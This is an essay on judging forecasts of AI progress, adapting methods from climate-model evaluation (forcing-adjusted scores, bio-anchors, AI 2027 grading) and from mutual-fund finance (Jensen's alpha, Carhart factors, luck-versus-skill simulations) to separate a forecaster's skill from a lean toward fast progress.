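Waiting a few weeks to extrapolate almost doubles the prediction, whichever doubling time we use. Todd's six-hour forecast was well above the faster trend in April, but by June it was slightly below even the slower one. Anyone who compares people with a trend therefore has to start the trend from the record those people could see when they answered.

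Fitting a line through many models, instead of joining the first record to the last, makes the result less sensitive to any single release. The forecaster still has to choose which period to fit. A line through five years of data will respond slowly to a real change of pace, but with only one year of data, a lucky release may look like such a change.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Baselines have their own lean toward slow or fast progress. A no-change baseline predicts the slowest progress possible on a record that never falls. A trend fitted to a long window tends to predict too little progress when growth is speeding up, and one fitted to a short window tends to predict too much just after a burst of growth. Someone who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can make almost any group of forecasters look good or bad, as the FrontierMath table shows.

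The organisers should write down the extrapolation rule before the questions close, including the window, the scale, the starting value and whose measurements count. They should also report results against several rules. A group that beats a forecast of no change but loses to every trend has mainly shown that it knows AI is improving. If it beats the slow trends and loses to the fast ones, or the reverse, its lean toward fast or slow progress may explain the result. Beating all of them is much better evidence of judgment, especially on questions where some rules overestimated progress and others underestimated it.

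Even a steep trend can underestimate growth. Many respondents to the 2025 survey explained their revenue forecasts by saying that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. At that rate, it would have reached about $75 billion by the end of July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then. A forecaster could have beaten the trend on this question simply by being more optimistic.

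One extrapolation rule won't suit every part of AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A baseline based on the pace of progress in mathematics would have been too fast for some other skills.

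Where a prediction market covers the same question, copying the market's price is much harder to beat than extrapolating a trend, because the price already reflects other people's judgment. *The copier line* found that none of the forecasters it tested on ForecastBench's market questions, most of them AI systems, reliably beat the copied price. An AI system could have scored well on those questions by copying prices, without knowing anything the market didn't. Comparing a forecaster with the market also removes most of any lean the two share, so the remaining difference is closer to individual skill.

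### Choosing the right trend

Forecasters who did well on AI can object that this standard gives them no credit for their main achievement, which was picking the right trend. In early 2025, they had to decide whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Extending a line from 2% to 91% is easy once we know that the line was right. On this view, scoring forecasters against the best of several trends compares them with a choice made after the results were known.

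Objecting to a baseline chosen after the outcome is known is fair, and Steinhardt's forecast for MATH shows that choosing a trend can take judgment. His group expected progress to slow after Minerva's big jump, and its forecast came within a few points of the outcome. But one good choice isn't enough to establish skill. Expecting a similar slowdown would have made every trend forecast for FrontierMath in September 2026 less accurate.

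Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes that had led him to predict slow progress, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. He may have learned which trend to trust, or he may have shifted toward predicting faster progress just before another fast year, and either change would improve his scores for 2026.

More correct choices of trend would help to tell skill from a lean toward fast progress only if the choices were independent, because someone who guesses right about one speed-up will pick the right trend for every quantity that depends on it.

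A simple way to test the claim is to turn the habit into a baseline. One rule would always extend the steepest recent trend, and another the shallowest. A forecaster who merely leans toward fast progress will do about as well as the steepest-trend rule in every period, whether that rule does well or badly. A forecaster who can tell which trend will hold should beat both rules over several changes in the pace of progress, by following the steep trend on something like FrontierMath in 2026 and a slower one on something like MATH in 2023.

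## Scoring climate and AI forecasts given what drove the outcome

Which trend holds depends partly on things AI researchers don't control, such as how much investors spend. Someone who understands AI well can still forecast badly if investors spend more than she expected. Climate scientists have a method for separating errors in understanding from errors about outside factors, because their predictions of warming depend on future emissions, which climate models can't derive from physics.

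### Physics and emissions

Greenhouse gases warm the planet by trapping extra energy. Climate scientists call a change in the planet's energy balance a *forcing* and measure it in watts per square metre. A climate model calculates the warming that follows from a given forcing, so a projection can fail because the model's physics or the assumed emissions were wrong.

In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 against temperatures up to 2017. They first compared predicted and observed warming over time. Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, using a quantity called the implied transient climate response:

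implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying that figure by a model's predicted warming per unit of forcing gives the warming it predicts for a doubling. A model with good physics should get this number right even if the carbon dioxide levels fed into it were far too high.

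A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on warming over time, while four predicted too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent on warming per unit of forcing. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the evaluation, divides projections into the same two parts and points out that the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model.

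The best-known case is a 1988 study by the climate scientist James Hansen, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Of its three scenarios, the one Hansen thought most plausible, Scenario B, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Roughly half of that error came from the emissions it assumed. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the range of uncertainty.

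### Errors that cancelled

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score against a forecast of no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
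| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Allowing for forcing raised eight of the scores, lowered eight and left one the same, and the average didn't change. Several of the projections whose scores fell date from the early 1970s. Their models left out the heat that the oceans slowly absorb, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. The projections also left out every cause of forcing except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, and Mitchell's projection had the second-highest score of all on warming over time. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes from the evaluation that models are right "for mostly the right reasons", but these early projections are the exceptions.

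The rise from ten consistent projections to 14 also slightly overstates how much better the projections did on the second measure. Nobody knows the real forcing exactly, and for 13 of the 17 projections the skill score's uncertainty range is wider on that measure than on the first. A wider range makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

Hansen's scenarios show another limit of dividing warming by forcing. All three came from one model, so their warming per unit of forcing should have been about the same. But in Scenario C the forcing stopped rising around 2000 while the simulated planet kept warming, because oceans warm slowly. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing gave a response that was far too high. The method works best when the assumed and actual forcing paths are fairly similar.

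### The same split for AI

In AI, the drivers include investment, computing power and more efficient algorithms. How much capability those drivers yield corresponds to the physics in a climate forecast.

Suppose the record on a benchmark is 50%, and three groups forecast what it will be in two years. Over those two years, computing power grows 100-fold, and each tenfold increase adds 1.0 to the record's log-odds, so the record reaches 88%.

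| Group | Growth it expected | Log-odds it expected per tenfold increase | Its forecast | Its forecast given the actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10-fold | 1.0 | 73% | 88% |
| B | 100-fold | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| C | 1,000-fold | 0.67 | 88% | 79% |

A and B made the same forecast, so they get the same score under any ordinary scoring method. But A was right about the effect of computing power and underestimated how much there would be, while B was right about the amount and underestimated its effect. C's forecast, like Mitchell's, was right because two errors cancelled.

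Allowing for what drove the outcomes could also recover some of the information lost when a common shock affects many questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 between them count as only 1.9 independent ones. If growth in computing power caused four fifths of the variation the questions share, removing its effect would lower the correlation to 0.17, and the 20 questions would count as 4.8.

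### The biological-anchors model

The AI forecast that most resembles a climate model is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using several comparisons with biology (the "anchors"), such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated the growth of *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her forecast was the date when available effective compute would reach the required amount, with a median in the early 2050s.

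In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares the model's inputs, and those of a 2023 extension by the researcher Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's figures for what happened. The table's figure for expected growth in computation follows from the other two.

| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
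| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, which required foreseeing the huge data centres of the following years. About three quarters of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) came from algorithms, the input she wrote that she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on harder and less clearly defined tasks. Alexander notes that later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve.

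Differences in yearly growth matter a great deal over such distances. Covering twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's version of the model moves its date from 2043 to about 2030. He concludes that one bad estimate spoiled a mostly sound forecast.

The recalculation he cites, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), supports this less clearly. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. If we average over the two orders in which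 the changes can be applied, as Satopää and colleagues did with bias, information and noise, faster growth explains only about 40% of the shift. The rest comes from a revised view of the response, here the computation needed for automation, and that revision depends on an estimate that Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

Cotra's estimate of the required computation may also have had problems. Cotra judged that AI in 2020 was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reader's point, from David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI of 2020, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

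Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency separately from capability. An algorithm counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computation. So saying that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress partly means that AI improved more than she expected. If we count only money and hardware as drivers, she forecast the drivers nearly correctly, and most of her error was in how capability would respond to them. Climate scientists don't have this problem because they can estimate forcing from the gases and particles in the air without using the temperature record.

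After substituting real inputs into a climate model, researchers can compare its output with the temperature record. Doing the same with Cotra's model produces another forecast, and until human-level AI arrives, we can only compare that forecast with what other people now expect.

### *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted both drivers, such as computing power, and results, such as AI capability, and many of its dates have now passed. The AI Futures Project's early 2026 grading put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, and the clearest lag was in capability, on SWE-Bench Verified. The scenario therefore scores better when a grader gives drivers more weight. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, and averaging all 15 individually gives a pace of 75%. The project preferred to average by category, which gives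 computing power less weight, because most of its uncertainty was about how much capability a given amount of computing power would produce.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Progress may have sped up relative to the scenario, but the project had also changed its list of predictions. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-Bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

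Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's figure for Anthropic looks right or even a little low. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17 billion last quarter* (2026), the company took in $16.8 billion from July to September, a yearly rate of $67 billion, and revenue was rising quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a rate of $81 billion at the end of October, compared with the scenario's $55 billion for the end of the year.

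The graders' own summary partly hides the difference between revenue and valuations. One of the graders explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the published pace of 80% for company finances averages revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which had been behind.

So the money came faster than the scenario predicted, and the capabilities came more slowly. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were also too low on money and too high on capabilities. She remarked on Planned Obsolescence that this reverses the usual view, in which people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. A steady lean toward fast progress doesn't explain errors in opposite directions.

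A pace below 100% is also weak evidence that the AI 2027 team leaned toward fast progress. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that most of the team expected things to happen later than the scenario shows, and he suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Events should move more slowly than such a scenario four times in five.

### Computing forecasts in the 2022 tournament

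The AI experts led the superforecasters by nearly the same margin on each of the four AI questions. Forecasting more computing power would produce this pattern. The tournament's questions about hardware prices, AI spending and algorithmic efficiency allow a partial check of this explanation.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' answers differed substantially from Cotra's on all three. Since Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, the superforecasters were probably further from the truth on both. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, it gave only a 3% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030. So the superforecasters' pessimism about AI seems to have come at least partly from pessimism about spending and hardware prices.

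*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that the tournament collected no forecasts of how much computation transformative AI would need, although this has a very large effect on the model's output. Without such forecasts from each group, we can't say whether the experts understood AI better or only expected more spending.

An analyst with the individual records could estimate that view as Hausfather and colleagues did, by dividing each person's expected gain on MATH by the growth in computing power that person expected. This would include only people who answered both kinds of question. If the experts and superforecasters had similar ratios, the experts' lead came from their forecasts of computing power. But so few AI experts answered some questions that the comparison might be too noisy to show whether the ratios differed.

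### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Hausfather and colleagues included only studies that gave a path for carbon dioxide along with the warming. Most AI forecasts consist of a number and a date, with no path for investment. After a period of fast progress, someone who predicted slow progress can always say that she would have been right if investment had grown normally, and nobody can check.

A written model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the comments on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that social pressure may have settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. Alexander replied that she had found only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little room to adjust that number. The reader answered that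 Cotra's 2022 update moved her date earlier through about five other changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other parts of the model.

Neither side can prove its case. When we replace one input to a forecast and keep the rest, we assume that the forecaster would have kept the rest too. This assumption favors anyone whose model has many inputs, because at least one will usually be wrong in a direction that excuses the forecast's error.

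### When progress attracts the money

Warming has little effect on emissions over a few decades, so climate scientists can treat emissions as given. But in AI, more computing power produces better systems, which bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. A company makes commitments that large because it expects its models to be worth the money.

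Adjusting for investment can therefore take away credit that a forecaster earned. Suppose an AI system will pass a benchmark only if a new training method works. Ana gives the method a 90% chance of working and Ben gives it 50%. Both believe that investors will spend heavily 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The method works, investors spend heavily and the system passes the benchmark.

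Without any adjustment, Ana's Brier score is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.25. Now suppose we score the forecasts they would have made after learning about the investment. By Bayes' rule, these are 99% for Ana and 90% for Ben, which score about 0.0001 and 0.01. Ana's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.01 because the news about investment gave Ben most of the information she already had, even though she was the one who understood the method.

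Adjusting for drivers may still be worthwhile. A forecaster who merely guessed that investors would get excited would also lose her lead after this adjustment, and in her case that might be fair. But we can't distinguish her from Ana by the adjusted score alone.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often decide which forecasts to examine after seeing what happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis and Italian scientists convicted in 2012 for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake. (Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.) If people look at forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

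The same paper shows how badly this can distort a ranking. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a random part with twice the variance. The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part, while the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
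| Always says zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but does better on the highest outcomes. Outcomes that high are usually due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster's prediction is on average 1.33 too low. The extremist's prediction averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

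A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average over all possible outcomes, so it gives no protection when the outcome determines which questions count. If an organiser counts a question only when the event occurs, the best forecast is always 100%.

Judging AI forecasters by the mathematics results of 2026 biases the evaluation, because those results drew attention by exceeding expectations. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting all the cases by outcome and grading each group separately also biases it. A hit rate, for example, covers only the events that happened, so it rewards exaggeration unless we read it together with the false-alarm rate.

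Lerch and colleagues note that sorting questions by the forecast is safe. We can take all the events a person rated at 70% or more and check how many happened. For someone who cares most about extreme results, they recommend scoring rules that give more weight to extreme values. An organiser could use the continuous ranked probability score and give more weight to penalties at high cutoffs, as long as every question stays in the set.

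### Asking for conditions in advance

Organisers can avoid disputes about unstated conditions by asking forecasters for them before the results are known. They might divide spending on the largest training run into bands, then ask each forecaster how likely each band is and how likely an AI system is to beat a given benchmark if spending is in that band. Once the results are known, they would score the probabilities for the bands and the benchmark forecast for the band that occurred.

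The forecast to be scored is selected after the fact, but this doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma, because the selection depends on spending and not on whether the benchmark is beaten. For example, a person's answer for high spending counts only if spending is high. She does best by reporting what she believes for each spending band.

With a logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the two parts add up exactly:

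−log P(band and result) = −log P(band) − log P(result given band)

If a forecaster gives high spending a 40% chance, and gives the benchmark a 70% chance of being beaten if spending is high, her penalties when both happen are 0.92 and 0.36. The total, about 1.27, is the same penalty she would have received for forecasting a 28% chance of both.

The formula splits Ana's total lead over Ben, 0.588, into 0.495 from the spending forecast and 0.093 from the benchmark forecast. She keeps her credit as long as organisers report both parts, but most of it is labelled as skill at forecasting spending, even though she was right about spending only because she was right about the method. Organisers would have had to think of asking about the method to credit her for it directly.

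People also have to be able to check whether the conditions were met. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for example. Stating this assumption openly is an improvement, since the authors had previously made different assumptions. But if progress turns out slower than they forecast, they and their critics could disagree about whether it went as fast as was feasible.

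Hansen's 1988 climate scenarios had measurable conditions but left gaps between them. Actual forcing grew faster than in Scenario C and more slowly than in Scenario B, so later scientists had to estimate what the model would have predicted in between. AI forecasts could avoid such gaps by using bands that cover every possible level of spending, but each extra band gives forecasters another question to answer, and only the answer for the band that occurs can be scored.

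## How finance separates a fund manager's skill from market exposure

When share prices rise, funds that take more market risk earn more, so their managers look more skilled. In the 1960s, economists worked out how to subtract the part of a fund's return that came from the market. Their method also works for forecasters, with the pace of AI progress in place of the market.

Harrison's *Jack Treynor and the Birth of the Quants* describes an early attempt to separate a manager's skill from market exposure. In the mid-1960s, the economist Jack Treynor was working on a consulting project about Yale University's endowment, whose returns looked poor. Alumni were urging the university to hire fashionable managers, and they had Jerry Tsai in mind. Treynor found that Tsai's fund tended to move twice as far as the market, during a period when the market was rising strongly. After Treynor adjusted for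 this, Tsai had no advantage left.

### Exposure and alpha

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, turned this idea into a regression, which fits a straight line through a set of points, one for each year. The *excess return* is the return above what a safe government bond paid.

fund's excess return = α + β × (market's excess return) + random error

*Beta* (β) is the fund's exposure to the market, and *alpha* (α) is the average return that exposure doesn't explain. Suppose a fund with a beta of 1.5 earns 30% when the market's excess return is 20%, and loses 30% when it is −20%. Market exposure accounts for all of both returns, so the fund's alpha is zero. A second fund earns 25% in the good year and loses 15% in the bad one, which gives it a beta of 1 and an alpha of 5%. An investor who saw only the good year would choose the first fund because it earned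 more, even though only the second has a positive alpha.

Jensen applied the regression to 115 American funds, with 10 to 20 years of returns for each. Their average beta was 0.84, so they took less risk than the market, and comparing their returns directly with a share index would have been unfair to them in a rising market. Even with the adjustment for beta, their average alpha was −1.1% a year. Adding back management expenses raised it only to −0.4%.

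Three funds had a statistically significant positive alpha. But if all 115 managers had a true alpha of zero, about five or six funds would reach significance by luck, so Jensen found very little evidence that any manager could predict share prices.

### When one factor is not enough

Alpha is the return that the regression leaves unexplained, so it can reflect exposure to a factor the analyst left out as well as skill. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart used records of 1,892 funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return, then followed each group for a year.

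After adjusting only for the market, Carhart found an alpha of 2.6% a year for the funds with the previous year's highest returns and −5.4% for those with the lowest, which made both skill and incompetence look lasting. He then added three more factors: the returns of small companies relative to large ones, of cheap shares relative to expensive ones, and of shares that had recently risen relative to those that had recently fallen, which is called *momentum*.

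The top group returned about 8 percentage points a year more than the bottom group. The added factors explained 4.6 points of this gap, fund expenses 0.7 and trading costs about 1. Nearly all of the rest came from the bottom group's unusually poor results.

Momentum mattered most, but the winning managers had not pursued it as a strategy. With so many funds, some happened to own a lot of the previous year's best shares, which tended to keep rising for a while. More than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it the following year. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for his period but found no significant persistence in fund returns from 1994 to 2018.

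### Simulating a world without skill

Among thousands of funds, some will have a large alpha by chance. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, measured how many, using data on 3,156 American funds from January 1984 to September 2006.

They first subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, leaving funds with realistic ups and downs but a true alpha of zero. Then they drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from the drawn months. Because the true alphas were zero, any alpha that appeared was luck. They did this 10,000 times and compared the results with the real funds. Some alphas are estimated more precisely than others, so they compared t-statistics, which are alphas divided by their standard errors.

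| Position among the funds | Real funds, after costs | Average simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (near the worst) | −3.87 | −2.50 |
| 50th | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| 90th | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 99th (near the best) | 2.47 | 2.45 |

Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year. Yet their t-statistics were lower than those at the same percentile in simulations where every manager earned back exactly their costs. Only the top few percent did as well as their simulated counterparts. Some of those managers probably had skill, but nothing in their returns distinguished them from lucky managers without it.

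Before expenses, the results are consistent with true alphas having a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The typical standard error of one fund's alpha was about 3.4%, so only about an eighth of the variation in measured alphas would reflect skill. If a fund seems to beat its benchmark by 5% a year before expenses, our best guess of its true alpha is therefore about 0.6%.

Each simulation used the same months for every fund, so funds that tend to rise and fall together still did. This matters because correlated funds, like correlated questions, have a small effective sample size. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, compared this method on British funds with one that ignores the correlation. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under the method that ignores the correlation, and all of them failed under the method that preserves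 it.

### Timing the market

A manager can also do well by changing exposure at the right moments. According to Hull Tactical's *Got Gamma?* (2017), Treynor and Kay Mazuy asked in 1966 whether funds were more volatile in years when the market did well than in years when it did badly. If a manager buys more shares before a rise and sells some before a fall, the fund's returns will follow a curve that gets steeper as the market's return increases. Treynor and Mazuy's test adds a squared term to the regression to detect that curve:

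fund's excess return = α + βm + γm² + random error

where m is the market's excess return.

Suppose a manager's fund has a beta of 1.5 in a year when the market gains 20% and 0.5 in a year when it loses 20%. The fund gains 30% and loses 10%. In a third year, neither the market nor the fund moves. A straight line fitted to the three years has a slope of 1 and an alpha of 6.7%, which looks like skill at picking shares. The curve fits perfectly with an alpha of zero and a positive γ (0.025), so the 6.7% is all due to timing under that model.

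Jensen had noticed that successful market timing would raise alpha in his straight-line regression, so the poor results of the funds he studied are evidence against both stock picking and market timing skill. The curve can also mislead. In *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance*, standard measures showed signs of abnormal performance, including market timing, in simulated funds with no special ability.

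### The same regression for forecasters

To apply Jensen's regression to forecasters, we need something to stand in for the market's return. A natural choice is the *surprise*, meaning how far progress beat the consensus forecast in a given period. A group's *lead* is the consensus's penalty minus the group's own. The regression is then

lead = intercept + slope × surprise + random error

The slope measures the group's lean, and the intercept is its lead in a period with no surprise.

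Take the groups from the ten-event contest, and suppose the consensus gives every event a 50% chance. The surprise is +0.3 if eight events happen, 0 if five do and −0.3 if two do.

| Group | Lead if 8 happen | Lead if 5 happen | Lead if 2 happen | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (70% on all) | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| S (30% on all) | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
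| D (sorts, no lean) | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.09 |

The regression on all three periods ranks D first, although F beat D in the fast period. The fast period alone gives one equation with two unknowns. F's lead of 0.08 fits a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of −0.04 just as well as a slope of zero and an intercept of 0.08.

The intercept isn't a pure measure of skill, because F and S have no skill and their intercepts are below zero. If a forecast is d above the consensus and the outcome is s above it, the lead is

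s² − (s − d)² = 2ds − d²

So the slope is twice the lean, and a steady lean lowers the score by d² in every period, a little like the way fees reduce a fund's return. F's lean of 0.2 lowers its score by 0.04. Adding d² back gives F and S a skill of exactly zero and leaves D's at 0.09.

Investors often have to infer a fund's exposure from its returns, but forecasters state theirs openly. When we have the forecasts themselves, we can calculate where a lead came from without fitting a line. Averaging the last formula over many questions gives

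average lead = 2 × (average d × average s) + 2 × covariance of d and s − average d²

The first term is the gain or loss from the lean. The covariance is positive if a forecaster's predictions tend to be further above the consensus on questions where the outcome is also further above it, which takes luck or an ability to tell those questions from the others.

Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts are a small example. Taking Hypermind's medians as the consensus, Steinhardt was 8.9 points above it on MATH and 9.5 on MMLU, and the outcomes were 5.5 and 13.9 points above it. On average, his squared error was 96 squared points lower than that of the consensus. The lean added 178 to this lead, the covariance added 2.5, and the penalty for departing from the consensus subtracted 85. Almost all of his advantage therefore came from being about nine points higher on both tests. He gets no extra credit for having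 worked out that existing methods could already beat Hypermind's MMLU forecast.

### Changing a lean in time

Suppose another group, T, can't tell one event from another but gives every event 70% in the fast period and 30% in the slow one. It leads the consensus by 0.08 in both periods. The regression gives T a slope of zero and an intercept of 0.08, much like a group that sorts events. T has real skill at predicting the pace of progress, which corresponds to timing the market. A government deciding how soon to prepare for advanced AI might value that skill more than D's ability to sort events.

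Treynor and Mazuy's curve would be a poor test of timing here. D's leads of 0.03, 0.21 and 0.03 bend downward, which in a fund would suggest bad timing, but D never changed its lean. The bend appears because D's sorting gives it a larger lead when outcomes are mixed. A better test compares each group's lean in each period with the surprise that followed.

The change in lean also has to come before the change in pace. Todd's correction came more than a year after AI progress sped up, and it helped because the fast pace continued, much as Carhart's winning funds gained from shares that kept rising. A group that chose its lean by tossing a coin would be right in both of two periods a quarter of the time. It would take five correct choices in a row to bring the probability of succeeding by chance down to about 3%.

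Economists have tested economic forecasters in similar ways. In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, Rich and Tracy (2021) studied predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment collected by the European Central Bank. Some forecasters did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones, so a ranking based on only one kind of period would have misjudged those who did better in the other. Rich and Tracy separated periods by how hard they were to forecast rather than by the direction of the surprise, but in both cases a ranking based on one kind of period can mislead.

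*Are some forecasters really better than others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2011) used a simulation like those in the fund studies to test whether American professional forecasters were equally able, and found little evidence that some were better. *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better* (Clements, 2020) ran such a test on probability forecasts and, after allowing for the different economic conditions in which people had answered, found that some forecasters really were better. One possible reason is that newcomers find probabilities harder to give than single numbers.

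### Alpha for AI forecasters

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark that gives AI agents an alpha directly. The agents forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An agent's alpha is the market price's Brier score minus its own, so it is positive if the agent beats the market and zero if it copies the price. Using Murphy's terms, they split alpha into two parts:

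alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability)

This alpha is simpler than Jensen's because it subtracts the market's score without estimating the agent's exposure. An agent that leans toward fast progress more than the market does will still have a positive alpha in a fast period. If the market had priced all ten events at 50% and eight happened, Group F would have an alpha of 0.08.

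Splitting alpha into reliability and resolution would still help to explain that result. F's gain would come entirely from reliability, while D's alpha of 0.03 would combine a gain of 0.04 in resolution with a loss of 0.01 in reliability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect market prices to be nearly calibrated, which would leave little to gain from reliability. But prices that are well calibrated over many years can still be too low throughout one burst of progress.

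They also calculate how many forecasts it takes to detect a real edge. If an agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points on evenly balanced questions, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting its edge is about

0.139 / alpha²

Detecting an alpha of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The best agent on the published leaderboard has an alpha of 0.005 after 350 forecasts, which isn't statistically significant. The leaderboard is a simulation that uses the names of real models as labels, so it shows how the scoring works but is not evidence of which model forecasts best.

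The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov accept that several markets on one election would break this assumption, and questions on AI progress break it too. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, 350 questions would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A fund's benchmark is a price at which anyone can trade, but most questions about AI have no such price. An analyst has to use a crowd forecast or a panel's median instead, and the choice affects the alpha. The same AI expert might have a positive alpha against superforecasters and a negative one against company leaders.

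A fund with no alpha can still be worth owning, because shares have tended to return more than safe bonds over the long run as a reward for risk. By contrast, a lean toward fast progress makes forecasts more accurate on average only if the consensus is too low by more than half the size of the lean. If the consensus on AI benchmarks is too low year after year, the lean is useful, but anyone can get most of the benefit by adding a few points to the consensus. Investors do something similar when they buy a cheap index fund instead of paying a manager for market exposure.

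Forecasters also don't agree on what the common factor is. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the median forecasts were roughly right on benchmarks but only about half the actual figure for AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who leaned high only on revenue would have no exposure to a factor based on benchmarks, so the gain would look like alpha. That alpha might disappear if the analyst added a second factor for revenue, as the winners' alpha did when Carhart added momentum. But estimating slopes for more factors requires data from more periods.

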